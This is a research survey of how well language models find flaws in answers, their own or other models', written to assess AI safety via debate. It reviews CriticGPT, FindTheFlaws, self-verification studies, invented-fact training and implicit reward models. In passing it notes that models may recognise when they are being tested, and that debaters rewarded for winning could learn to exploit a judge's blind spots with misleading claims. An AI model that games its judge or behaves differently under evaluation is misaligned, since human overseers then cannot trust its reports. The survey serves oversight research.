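Some flaws may be impossible to put into words. The method assumes that a model can explain what is wrong with a bad answer, but Saunders and colleagues say that the critique-discrimination gap could remain large even after much effort. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater that has to argue for the most likely next word in an incomplete document. The debater may rate one word as the most likely because of many statistical patterns that it can't describe, while a less likely word is easier to defend. Because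 debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, training may favour the less likely word. The same could happen wherever a model's pattern recognition is better than its explicit reasoning. The gap would then cause false answers as well as missing objections.

The training method is another limitation, because a model that learns by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written, while debate is meant for cases where people would not have found the flaw. One trend seemed favourable: although labellers found fewer flaws in better models' summaries, better models' critiques of their own flawed summaries were helpful more often. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

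### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team revisited the gap with critics trained by reinforcement learning. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the code. The team trained one model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

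Planting the bugs largely solved the problem of ground truth, because contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was good overall. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to the lower agreement on overall quality. Their explanation is discouraging for open-ended work, where people may not know which flaws a critique should mention.

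CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A critique that made more claims was more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than the model alone while catching a similar number of real ones, so people could evidently reject some of its false claims.

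The critic also read answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it claimed to have found a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When contractors rechecked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings in only 6% of cases. The written critiques may not explain the whole difference, because the 24% figure covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and these may have been worse to begin with. If so, a yes-or-no judgement would have been enough to send them back for review.

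To measure the gap between what models can detect and what their critiques mention, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to say whether code contained a planted bug. They expected these models to show how much was detectable, but the models' scores did not predict well how the critics did. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still mentioned the bug about 54% of the time. The team tentatively concluded that training a model to give verdicts does not bring out all of its knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

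This weakens the test that Leike, one of the paper's authors, had described in an interview a year earlier, which uses a trained detector as the standard for the critiques. If the detector misses flaws that the critic can identify, the critic could match the detector and still leave out much of what it can identify. The 54% also somewhat overstates how well the critics do. It comes from the cases on which the detector did worst, and a critic that makes several claims about each program gets credit for the right one and, in this count, no penalty for the others.

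Critiques made no significant difference when contractors had twenty minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem was correct. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the generator had an unfair advantage, because they sampled a great many solutions to find pairs that people could not easily tell apart, but only one critique of each solution. A fair debate would presumably give the critic as much computation as its opponent.

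Nobody appears to have repeated the full three-way measurement on models from 2025 or 2026. Later studies compare verdicts with critiques in other ways or use the distinction to train better critics.

### Naming the right error

A critic can reject a flawed answer for a reason unrelated to the actual flaw. The published version of *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), shows how often this may happen. Its five datasets contain long solutions to difficult questions, and experts marked the errors in the flawed ones. A model labels each solution correct or flawed and then describes any error. A Claude model checks whether the description matches the expert's.

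The table gives the best result among eight models released between late 2024 and mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The verdict score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct solutions that a model accepts with the share of its accepted solutions that are correct.

| Material | Verdict score (F1) | Flaws correctly described | Comparison for descriptions |
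|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Problems that apply theorems | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not reported | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |

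Subtracting one column from another would not give a critique-discrimination gap, because the verdict score covers both correct and flawed solutions, the description score covers only flawed ones, and the best model may differ between columns. Comparing models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was clearly worse at describing the errors. A developer choosing a debater by its verdicts would have thought GPT-4o as good as the other two.

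Some of the shortfall in descriptions comes from the marking. Even when o3 could see the correct science solution next to the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time. Experts can reasonably disagree about where a solution first goes wrong, so 69.1% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The marking doesn't explain the whole shortfall, though, because no model located the first error as often without the correct solution as o3 did with it.

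The last row of the table is the most relevant to debate. It covers arguments that reach the right conclusion about whether a program is correct, but for the wrong reasons. The best model found the mistake in the argument only 40.1% of the time. Recchia and colleagues examined the common failures and found that both models and people missed subtle errors when the conclusion was right. A judge with this weakness would reward debaters for bad arguments whenever they were on the right side. However, the experts' low agreement suggests that some of these cases are ambiguous.

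### What earns a critic its reward

Critics often train on a signal that does not depend on whether the stated flaw is real. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), for example, describes critics that read a proposal for a machine-learning experiment and predict how it will turn out. Training on about 11,000 critiques written by Gemini first raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 49.9% to 62.4%, compared with 54.3% for Gemini-3.1-Pro without such training. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 if the verdict matched the result of running the experiment and −1 if it did not. The critic writes an analysis before its verdict, but the reward depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict reached for a wrong reason still receives +1.

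*ExecuCritic* (2026) adds a reward for correctly saying what is wrong with a program. Its critic learns to predict whether a program passes its tests, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a syntax error, a timeout or a wrong result. The record of the program's run supplies the correct type. These types are coarse, so a judge who hears that a program gives a wrong result still doesn't know which line to look at.

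Another approach is to reward critiques that lead to better answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a generator revises its program after reading the critique, and tests on the revised program determine the critic's reward. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses Saunders and colleagues' distinction between telling correct answers from incorrect ones and giving helpful feedback. It first rewards the critic for correct verdicts, then for useful feedback while keeping its verdicts accurate. Without that safeguard, critics can become too reluctant or too eager to find fault.

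But a better revision does not prove that the critique was right, because the generator may have found the mistake itself on a second reading. In the 2022 experiment, revising a summary eight times without a critique and keeping the best version seemed to work at least as well as revising it with one. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) makes the same objection to rewarding a critic for the final answer alone. The paper instead bases the reward on the whole sequence of first answer, critique and revision, and keeps training the critic as the generator improves. This suits a critic meant to help a particular generator, but a remark that is enough of a hint for a strong generator may not be enough for a debate judge to act on.

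*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) deals with the problem by filtering critiques. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. Without the second check, the filter would also keep critiques that are vague or had nothing to do with the improvement. Both the filter and the code critics rely on known correct answers, but debate is meant for questions where nobody knows the correct answer.

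### Flaws that models pass over in silence

Newer models often act on a flaw without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes inserting mistakes into the written reasoning of models that work through problems at length. The models often still reach the correct answer without mentioning the mistake. When they do, their internal activity differs from their activity on the unaltered reasoning. Adding or removing the pattern that marks this difference changes how well they detect errors. The model therefore contains information about the mistake that a debate judge, who would see only the text, would miss.

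Courtroom tests show similar behaviour in models that act as judges. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), counsel's argument contains a planted error, and the judge also has the correct record. Across 3,832 rulings by eight models, the error appeared in only 2.9%, but the judges named and rejected it in only about 9%. When the prompt stated that this was their duty, they did so in 25%. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84%, while some other models hardly changed. The judges did not necessarily notice the error in the remaining rulings, because they may have remembered the real case and ignored counsel's argument.

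The effect of the prompt and tests with faulty questions both suggest that part of the gap comes from habit. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares how models respond when they have to answer a faulty science question and when they are asked directly whether it has a problem. When asked directly, they recognise many faults that they pass over when answering, and a hint in the prompt gets them to catch a good share of the faults they would otherwise miss. A debater whose only job is to attack the other side's answer should have less of this trouble, since its task is to look for faults.

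Models can still fail at detection itself. *RPCBench* (2026) gave eleven models requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. On average, the models detected the false premise only 52% of the time, but when they did, they could usually locate it. If a study measures detection only from the reply, a model that noticed the false premise but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The 2022 design avoids this problem by asking for the verdict separately.

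*DistressBench* (2026), which tests replies to people in crisis, measures recognition separately, and on open-ended text. It gives a model a criterion that its reply failed to meet and checks whether the model can tell text that meets the criterion from text that does not. Failures to tell them apart account for only 4.1% of the marks that the models lost. But when a model was given its own account of what its reply had lacked, its new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. The models also often argued that the omission was right, for instance in 39.4% of cases where the reply should have pointed to practical help. A critic that took this view in a debate would not raise the omission, even though it could recognise it when given the criterion.

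## Models checking their own answers

Debate between two copies of a model works only if the model can find faults in answers it could have given itself. The most direct test is to have a model answer questions, judge its own answers and keep the ones it approves. If the kept answers are no better than the rest, its judgments are no use for finding its mistakes. These tests measure only whether a model can tell when an answer is flawed, which is the first condition for debate, but they do so in the case where shared blind spots should do the most harm.

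### Base models on school mathematics

Song and colleagues ran a broad study of this kind to examine self-improvement, in which a model trains on the answers that pass its own check. They measured the benefit of the check before any such training, because training can raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as teaching it the answer format that a benchmark expects. For a similar reason, they used base models, which are trained only to predict text. Chat models receive further training, which for some, such as Llama 3.1, already includes a round of self-improvement.

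The main tests used the MATH benchmark and GSM8K, a set of 1,320 school-level word problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. Besides the bare label and the reasoned verdicts and scores described earlier, Song and colleagues tried a tournament, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

They report that the smallest models, including Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing from nearly all formats, but their detailed figures are less clear-cut. With the bare label, Qwen-2 0.5B gained between 3.4 and 4.6 points at three of four cut-offs and lost 6.6 points at the other, and Llama-2 7B gained about 2 points at two cut-offs. But when these three models had to reason before giving a verdict or a score, none of them gained as much as one point. Any ability they had to judge answers did not come from reasoning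 in words, which a debater would have to do.

How the gap changes with model size depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 series on GSM8K. Each model reasoned about its answers, rated them from 1 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 8.

| Qwen-1.5 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% |
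| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% |

From 4B upwards, the absolute gap stays close to 2 points. Better models leave less room for improvement, and Song and colleagues also found that a stronger generator's mistakes were harder for any given verifier to detect. The relative gap, which adjusts for the smaller room for improvement, rises with model size except for a dip at 7B, and other series showed a similar rise. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, so each tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of percentage points within a series, though that number would differ between series.

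This is the study's most encouraging result for debate, since it suggests that larger models find a larger share of their own errors. However, the relative gap rises with the generator's accuracy even if the verifier gets no better. For a single question, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by a factor that depends only on the verifier:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (t / f)

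Here t is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The same factor removes a larger share of the remaining errors when most answers are already right. A rough calculation, which treats all of a model's answers as answers to one question, gives a factor of 1.04 for the 1.8B model in the table and 1.14 for the 72B model. With the smaller model's factor, the 72B model would have gained 0.8 points instead of 2.5. So judgement improved with size, but part of the rise in the relative gap comes from better answering. The true factors are probably higher, because filtering can't help on questions where a model's answers are all right or all wrong.

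The gains were also modest. Across 21 base models on GSM8K, no reasoned verdict or score produced a relative gap above 22%. The trend disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It held for Llama-2's chat models, but there are only three of them. A debater would have had much more training than a base model, so the trend may not apply to it. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models in particular gain very little from checking their own answers.

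Repeating the check would probably not have uncovered many more errors. In a small test, Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models check each answer 64 times, and the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers. Combining two kinds of check worked better. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points with the bare label, 2.8 with the score, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

In the tournament, each round generally helped less than the one before. The wrong answers left after the early rounds were increasingly ones the verifier mistook for right, so further rounds with the same verifier could eliminate few of them.

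### Trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues then looked at two tasks where theory makes opposite predictions. They expected no gap on trivia, because a model that has never learned a fact should be no better at recognising it than at recalling it. The distinction between P and NP suggests a large gap on sudoku. They used 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 288 four-by-four sudokus, each with a single solution.

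The table compares the Qwen-2 series' results on trivia and sudoku with its results on the word problems. For the word problems and trivia, the models judged their answers with only a label, without reasoning first, and kept the top-scoring fifth. For sudoku, they reasoned before giving a verdict.

| Qwen-2 model | Word problems: accuracy | Word problems: gap | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
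|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 points | 6.5% | −0.1 points | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 5.3 points | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 76.4% | 4.7 points | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia gap stayed below one point for every model size in every series, and was often negative. The bare-label format can't fully explain this, because the same models gained 2 to 5 points with it on the word problems. But Song and colleagues didn't test any other format on trivia. Reasoning about an answer might have revealed, for example, a date that conflicted with other information the model had learned.

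The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking their sudoku answers, even though checking one of these grids means looking for repeated numbers in twelve groups of four and comparing the grid with the clues. Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to about 26%, a far larger gain than it made on the word problems. Size alone did not guarantee a gain. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points from a starting accuracy of 1.7%, while Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 70B both lost accuracy. Llama-2 70B started at 0.86% and lost 0.86 points, so its filter discarded practically every right answer.

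Song and colleagues suggest, after seeing their results, that most models' training data contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus. If they are right, whether a model has learned to check a kind of problem matters more than how easy that kind is to check in theory. Even Qwen-2 72B was far from reliable at checking sudokus, since about three quarters of the grids it kept were wrong.

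### How self-training uses up the gap

The next experiment trained each of four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, on the answers that had passed that model's own check, then repeated the procedure. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same pace for every size. On MATH this took four rounds. When the 7B model checked its answers with the bare label, its gap was nearly gone after one round.

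A gap of zero at this stage means that the models' verdicts no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, though the models could still be making mistakes. Song and colleagues also counted how often at least one of k answers to a question was right. This share rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k, so the model was losing right answers that it had occasionally produced before.

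The loss disappeared when the true answers replaced the 7B model's own verdicts, but it came back when the much larger 72B model gave the verdicts. On some questions the verifier approved a wrong answer, and training then made the 7B model give that answer more often.

Debate training could run into the same trouble, because any training against a fallible check favours the errors that the check misses. But a debater is also rewarded for finding flaws, so its ability to check might improve along with its answers. The models in this experiment were trained only on answers and got no reward for better verdicts. The vanishing gap is therefore a warning about filtering with an untrained verifier, and it leaves open whether a critic that is also being trained could improve as fast as the answers it checks.

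### GPT-4 in a loop with itself

Some earlier results were much worse. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They doubt that the classical argument from computer science applies to language models at all. If a model works by something like retrieving material similar to its training data, they argue, then a problem's theoretical difficulty should have little to do with how well the model solves or checks it.

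GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked it to judge and criticise that solution. The loop stopped if GPT-4 approved the solution. Otherwise, the solution and the critique went into the next prompt and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The four tasks had 100 problems each. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem with disguised names, such as "succumb" for an action.

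| Task | One attempt | Loop with GPT-4's own checks | Loop with a correct checking program | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

The program in the fourth column reported only whether a solution was right or wrong. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it did worse on three of the four tasks than it did with a single attempt. In graph colouring, it was slightly more likely to accept a wrong solution than a right one. Its verdicts were still correct 72% of the time, because most of the solutions in the test were wrong and it rejected nearly all of them, right or wrong. In the loop, it therefore rejected good colourings and went on to produce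 worse ones.

In Game of 24, by contrast, discarding the answers GPT-4 judged wrong would have raised the share of right answers from 5% to about 29%, at the error rates in the table. That would be a large positive gap by Song and colleagues' measure. Yet the loop solved only 3% of the puzzles. The error rates come from a separate test and may have been higher on GPT-4's own attempts. Misleading critiques could also have led later attempts away from the right answer. Because the loop tests judging, criticising and revising together, its failure on this task doesn't prove that the verdicts were useless.

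The two versions of Blocksworld best support the view that familiarity matters more than theoretical difficulty. Disguising the names leaves the logic of the planning problem intact, but GPT-4 went from rejecting 15.5% of correct plans to rejecting 97.1%. Song and colleagues' guess about sudoku fits this view. A debater with this weakness might check an argument well in familiar terms but fail when the same argument is put in unfamiliar ones, which would be a problem because debate is meant for unfamiliar questions.

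GPT-4's critiques contained errors. In graph colouring they mentioned connections that did not exist and often missed the real conflict. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong. Stechly and colleagues also doubt that the content of a critique matters much to the model that receives it. When a correct program checked the answers, naming the first error usually helped no more than saying "wrong", and in three tasks 25 fresh attempts with no feedback did better than either. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. In these tests the generator had to use the critique to improve its answer, whereas a debate judge only has to decide whether the critique is true.

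This evidence all comes from one 2023 model, released before developers trained models to reason at length. It shows how badly self-checking could fail at the time, but it can't be used to estimate how often self-checking fails now.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026), a related but broader study, finds that models from several families are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, whether these are multiple-choice questions, programs or multi-step problems. This finding does not contradict the positive gaps that Song and colleagues report for mathematics, because a verifier can be less accurate than the generator and still improve the answers it filters, as the example of the 90% generator showed.

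In the paper, models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly right. Explicit criteria in the prompt made their verdicts more accurate. Models do not all share one bias, since GPT-4 had the opposite tendency in graph colouring and rejected too much. The missed small errors are the more serious problem for debate, because a debater defending a false conclusion would want to write an answer that is wrong in only one place.

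### Teaching models invented facts

None of these studies can show where a gap comes from, because nobody knows exactly what text the models were trained on. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by making up 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and writing ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. The researchers then asked each model to name the cure. To test verification, they separately asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure and whether a false candidate was, and scored the answers by balanced accuracy. The training data included neither kind of question.

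All eight models learned to judge an answer correctly before they could reliably produce it. For a while, a model could recognise a fact well above chance but almost never produce it. With further training, this gap closed in most of the models, though the smallest Phi model still had one at the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have seen the gap open or close.

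Davidson and colleagues compare this with human memory, in which picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. They also note that a language model's verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer requires a whole sequence of correct choices. A model might connect the disease with the cure strongly enough to output "yes" but not to generate "Hoibalbali".

The models were then trained further on unrelated real facts, and their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to recognise the invented facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. Forgetting could therefore reopen a closed gap between recognising facts and producing them. This is moderately good news for debate. Debaters would go through a great deal of later training, and they might still object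 to a false claim after losing the ability to state the truth unprompted.

In the last and more troubling phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer, and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked for one, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to judge them. The training data had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong, and much real text also reports a change without denying what was true before. A debater with this weakness would leave an outdated claim unchallenged even though it would never make the claim itself, and an opponent rewarded for winning could learn to use such claims.

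The set-up differs from ordinary training in ways that may affect the results. The facts were short, isolated statements that required no chain of reasoning, and the models learned them after their main training. Davidson and colleagues expect the effects to be at least as strong with natural text, which states facts less often and less plainly, but they have not tested this directly.

### The same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

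Outsiders can't control what commercial models learn, so Davidson and colleagues used real facts that differ in how much people write about them. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write most about stock prices and least about lottery numbers, and more about recent years than earlier ones.

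The results followed the same sequence as in the controlled experiment. On the most obscure facts, the models could neither answer questions nor judge answers. With somewhat more coverage, they judged better than they answered, and on well-covered facts they did both well. They reached this last stage earliest on stock prices and never fully reached it on lottery numbers.

Asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at a low reasoning setting was right 50% of the time. When shown a score instead, it accepted the true one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues apply these rates to two people who disagree about a score. GPT 5.4, judging both claims, would accept only the true one in about 70% of cases and only the false one in 2.4%. In the rest it would accept both or neither. The calculation treats the two verdicts as independent.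 The experimenters also chose the false scores, whereas in a debate they would come from an opponent who had learned which ones the judge tends to believe.

Some false claims are much better than others for that purpose. In a further test, Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given place in the Billboard chart in a given week. The models rejected a false song less often if it had held that place in a nearby week than if it was picked at random from the top ten. The effect was strongest for the weeks immediately before and after, and had faded by the fifth week away. This resembles the behavior of the small models that accepted both old and new answers.

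Higher reasoning settings did not remove the gap. They barely changed how often the models answered correctly or how well they judged overall, but they made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false claims and reduced Gemini's bias toward saying yes. Smaller versions of the models had larger gaps, partly because they rarely gave right answers that the large versions missed. They also lost more of the ability to reject false claims than of the ability to accept true ones. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest, declined to answer most questions about the less well-covered facts but still judged claims about them. If a small model judged a debate, its tendency to agree would favour whichever side made the more plausible assertion.

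Some of the models appeared to recognise that they were being tested, which makes the results for the most capable ones harder to interpret.

### Why trivia showed no gap

These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' finding of no gap on trivia, because the two studies asked the models to judge different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues filtered answers that the model had written. Filtering can raise the score on a question only if the model's 128 answers include both right and wrong ones, so the gap is zero when a model always produces a fact and also when it recognises the fact but never produces it. The trivia experiment would therefore largely miss the early stage of learning, in which Davidson and colleagues found good verification and almost no generation.

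The wrong answers also differed in kind. A wrong answer that a model writes is usually one it finds likely, so the weak memory that led to the mistake may also lead the model to approve it. A wrong answer from outside has no such advantage. Song and colleagues also counted an answer as right only if it was on the dataset's list of accepted answers, so a verifier would have lost points for approving a correct answer missing from the list.

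This is an inference from the two designs, and nobody has tested it by running both measures on the same facts. Lu and colleagues do find that verification helps less on recall questions than on logic or mathematics questions, so facts may really be harder to check as well. Both situations matter for debate. A debater has to judge an opponent's claims, as in the experiments with invented facts, but if the opponent is a copy of the same model, the debater may also find those claims likely.

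A gap on factual questions would also do little to meet the later conditions of debate. A model that recognises a basketball score as wrong does so because the score is unfamiliar, so it has no argument to give the judge, who would need to look the score up.

### Recognising routes without finding any

A gap can also come from training a model to judge. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. An explicit reward model adds a separate scoring component to a language model. An implicit one uses the language model's own probabilities and scores an answer y to a question x by how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

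score(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In this formula, π is the model after training, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a constant. Implicit reward models often do worse than explicit ones. One proposed reason was that their task is harder, because raising an answer's score also makes the model more likely to write it. On that view, an implicit reward model would have to learn to produce right answers to recognise them.

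Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can judge answers correctly and still be unlikely to produce a right one. It can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its chance of producing a right answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If that chance rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the thousandfold increase is enough for the score to separate right from wrong, but the model would still need around a billion attempts to write a right answer.

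The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are generally hard to find but easy to check. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of proposed routes, one valid and one not. On new pairs, the implicit version preferred the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the explicit version 98.0%. When the researchers had the implicit version write its own routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

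This gap is very wide, and the model is far smaller than Llama-3 70B, which gained nothing from checking its four-by-four sudokus. The result is consistent with the suggestion that the sudoku models lacked practice at checking. But this model practiced with labels, which nobody can supply for the questions debate is meant for, though a simple program can supply them for Hamiltonian cycles. The result also depends on how close the invalid routes were to being valid, since a route with many missing connections is easier to reject than a route with only one.

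Razin and colleagues' main finding was that implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when answers were paraphrased or translated into another language, because they relied more on an answer's particular words than on its meaning. A verifier of this kind could score very well on familiar wording and still be misled by an opponent who worded a false claim differently.

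## One model checking another's answers

A test in which a model judges only its own answers resembles the task of a debate critic checking a copy of itself, but it leaves out debate's weaker judge. Experiments that pair many generators with many verifiers come closer to debate because some of the verifiers are weaker than the generator. They can also show whether a critic from another developer would find more errors than a copy would.

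Most of these experiments only check the verifier's verdicts against an answer key. A weak verifier's score therefore shows how well a judge would do without reading a debate, which is the baseline that debate has to beat.

### Weak and strong verifiers on the same answers

Besides testing self-checks, Song and colleagues had four Qwen-2 models judge one another's answers to the school word problems in GSM8K. The verifier reasoned about each answer and scored it, and the researchers kept the high-scoring answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this filtering added.

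| Generator (accuracy before filtering) | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26.2%) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B (48.8%) | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B (76.4%) | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B (81.7%) | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The 72B model added 21.6 points to the smallest model's answers but only 2.3 to its own. A debate judge is in the position of the smaller verifiers in the bottom row, which check the answers of a stronger model. The 7B model added 1.0 point to the 72B model's answers, about 6% of the possible improvement. The 0.5B model made them 3.1 points worse, so it must have tended to prefer the wrong ones.

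The bottom row also suggests a limit on what debate could add here. If the 7B judge had simply adopted a 72B critic's verdicts, the gain would have risen from 1.0 to 2.3 points. Written critiques might help a judge more than verdicts do, since it can check them and discard the bad ones, but a critic can't point out mistakes it misses, and this one misses most of those made by another copy of the same model.

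Part of the decline down the last column is a ceiling effect, which the odds formula for self-checks can roughly correct. If we treat all of a generator's answers as answers to one question, the 72B verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.6 for the smallest generator, then by 1.9, 1.4 and 1.2 for the larger ones. Pooling the questions probably exaggerates the decline that remains after this correction, but the larger models' mistakes do seem harder to catch.

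Song and colleagues report that gains regularly rise with the verifier's size and fall with the generator's. Llama-2 fits this pattern less closely. Its 70B model added slightly more to the 13B model's answers (5.0 points) than to the 7B model's (4.5), and its 7B model added about 0.3 points to answers from each of the three sizes.

### Hard questions and convincing mistakes

A verifier can fail by passing wrong answers or by rejecting right ones, and average gains don't show which. Zhou and colleagues measured the two failures separately in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. They measured a question's difficulty by the share of all the models' attempts that were correct.

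Verifiers accepted right answers more often on easier questions, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that this is because verifiers often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. On a hard question, the verifier's own solution is usually wrong, so it rejects a right answer that doesn't match.

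This habit can make a verifier worse than random guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones at random. It never accepts the right answer, and it rejects a wrong answer only when the generator picked the other wrong option, which happens half the time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%, the average of 0% and 50%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on the hardest text-reasoning questions.

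A verifier that judges an answer by solving the problem itself is a poor stand-in for a debate judge, which is supposed to be useful on questions it could not have answered. The theoretical case for debate relies on checks that take less work than solving the problem, and these verifiers often did not use such checks.

The generator's strength mainly affected how often the verifier caught wrong answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only questions that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the strong generator's errors did not simply come from harder questions. If half of each generator's answers were right and the verifier accepted 95% of those, 75% of the accepted answers from Llama-3.1-8B would be right, compared with only 53% from Qwen3-32B.

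The case studies suggest why a strong generator's mistakes can be harder to catch. A weak generator tends to contradict itself, which the verifier can notice. A strong one may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so every later step looks sound. Such a mistake already resembles the arguments that debate training might reward, although nobody trained these models to mislead.

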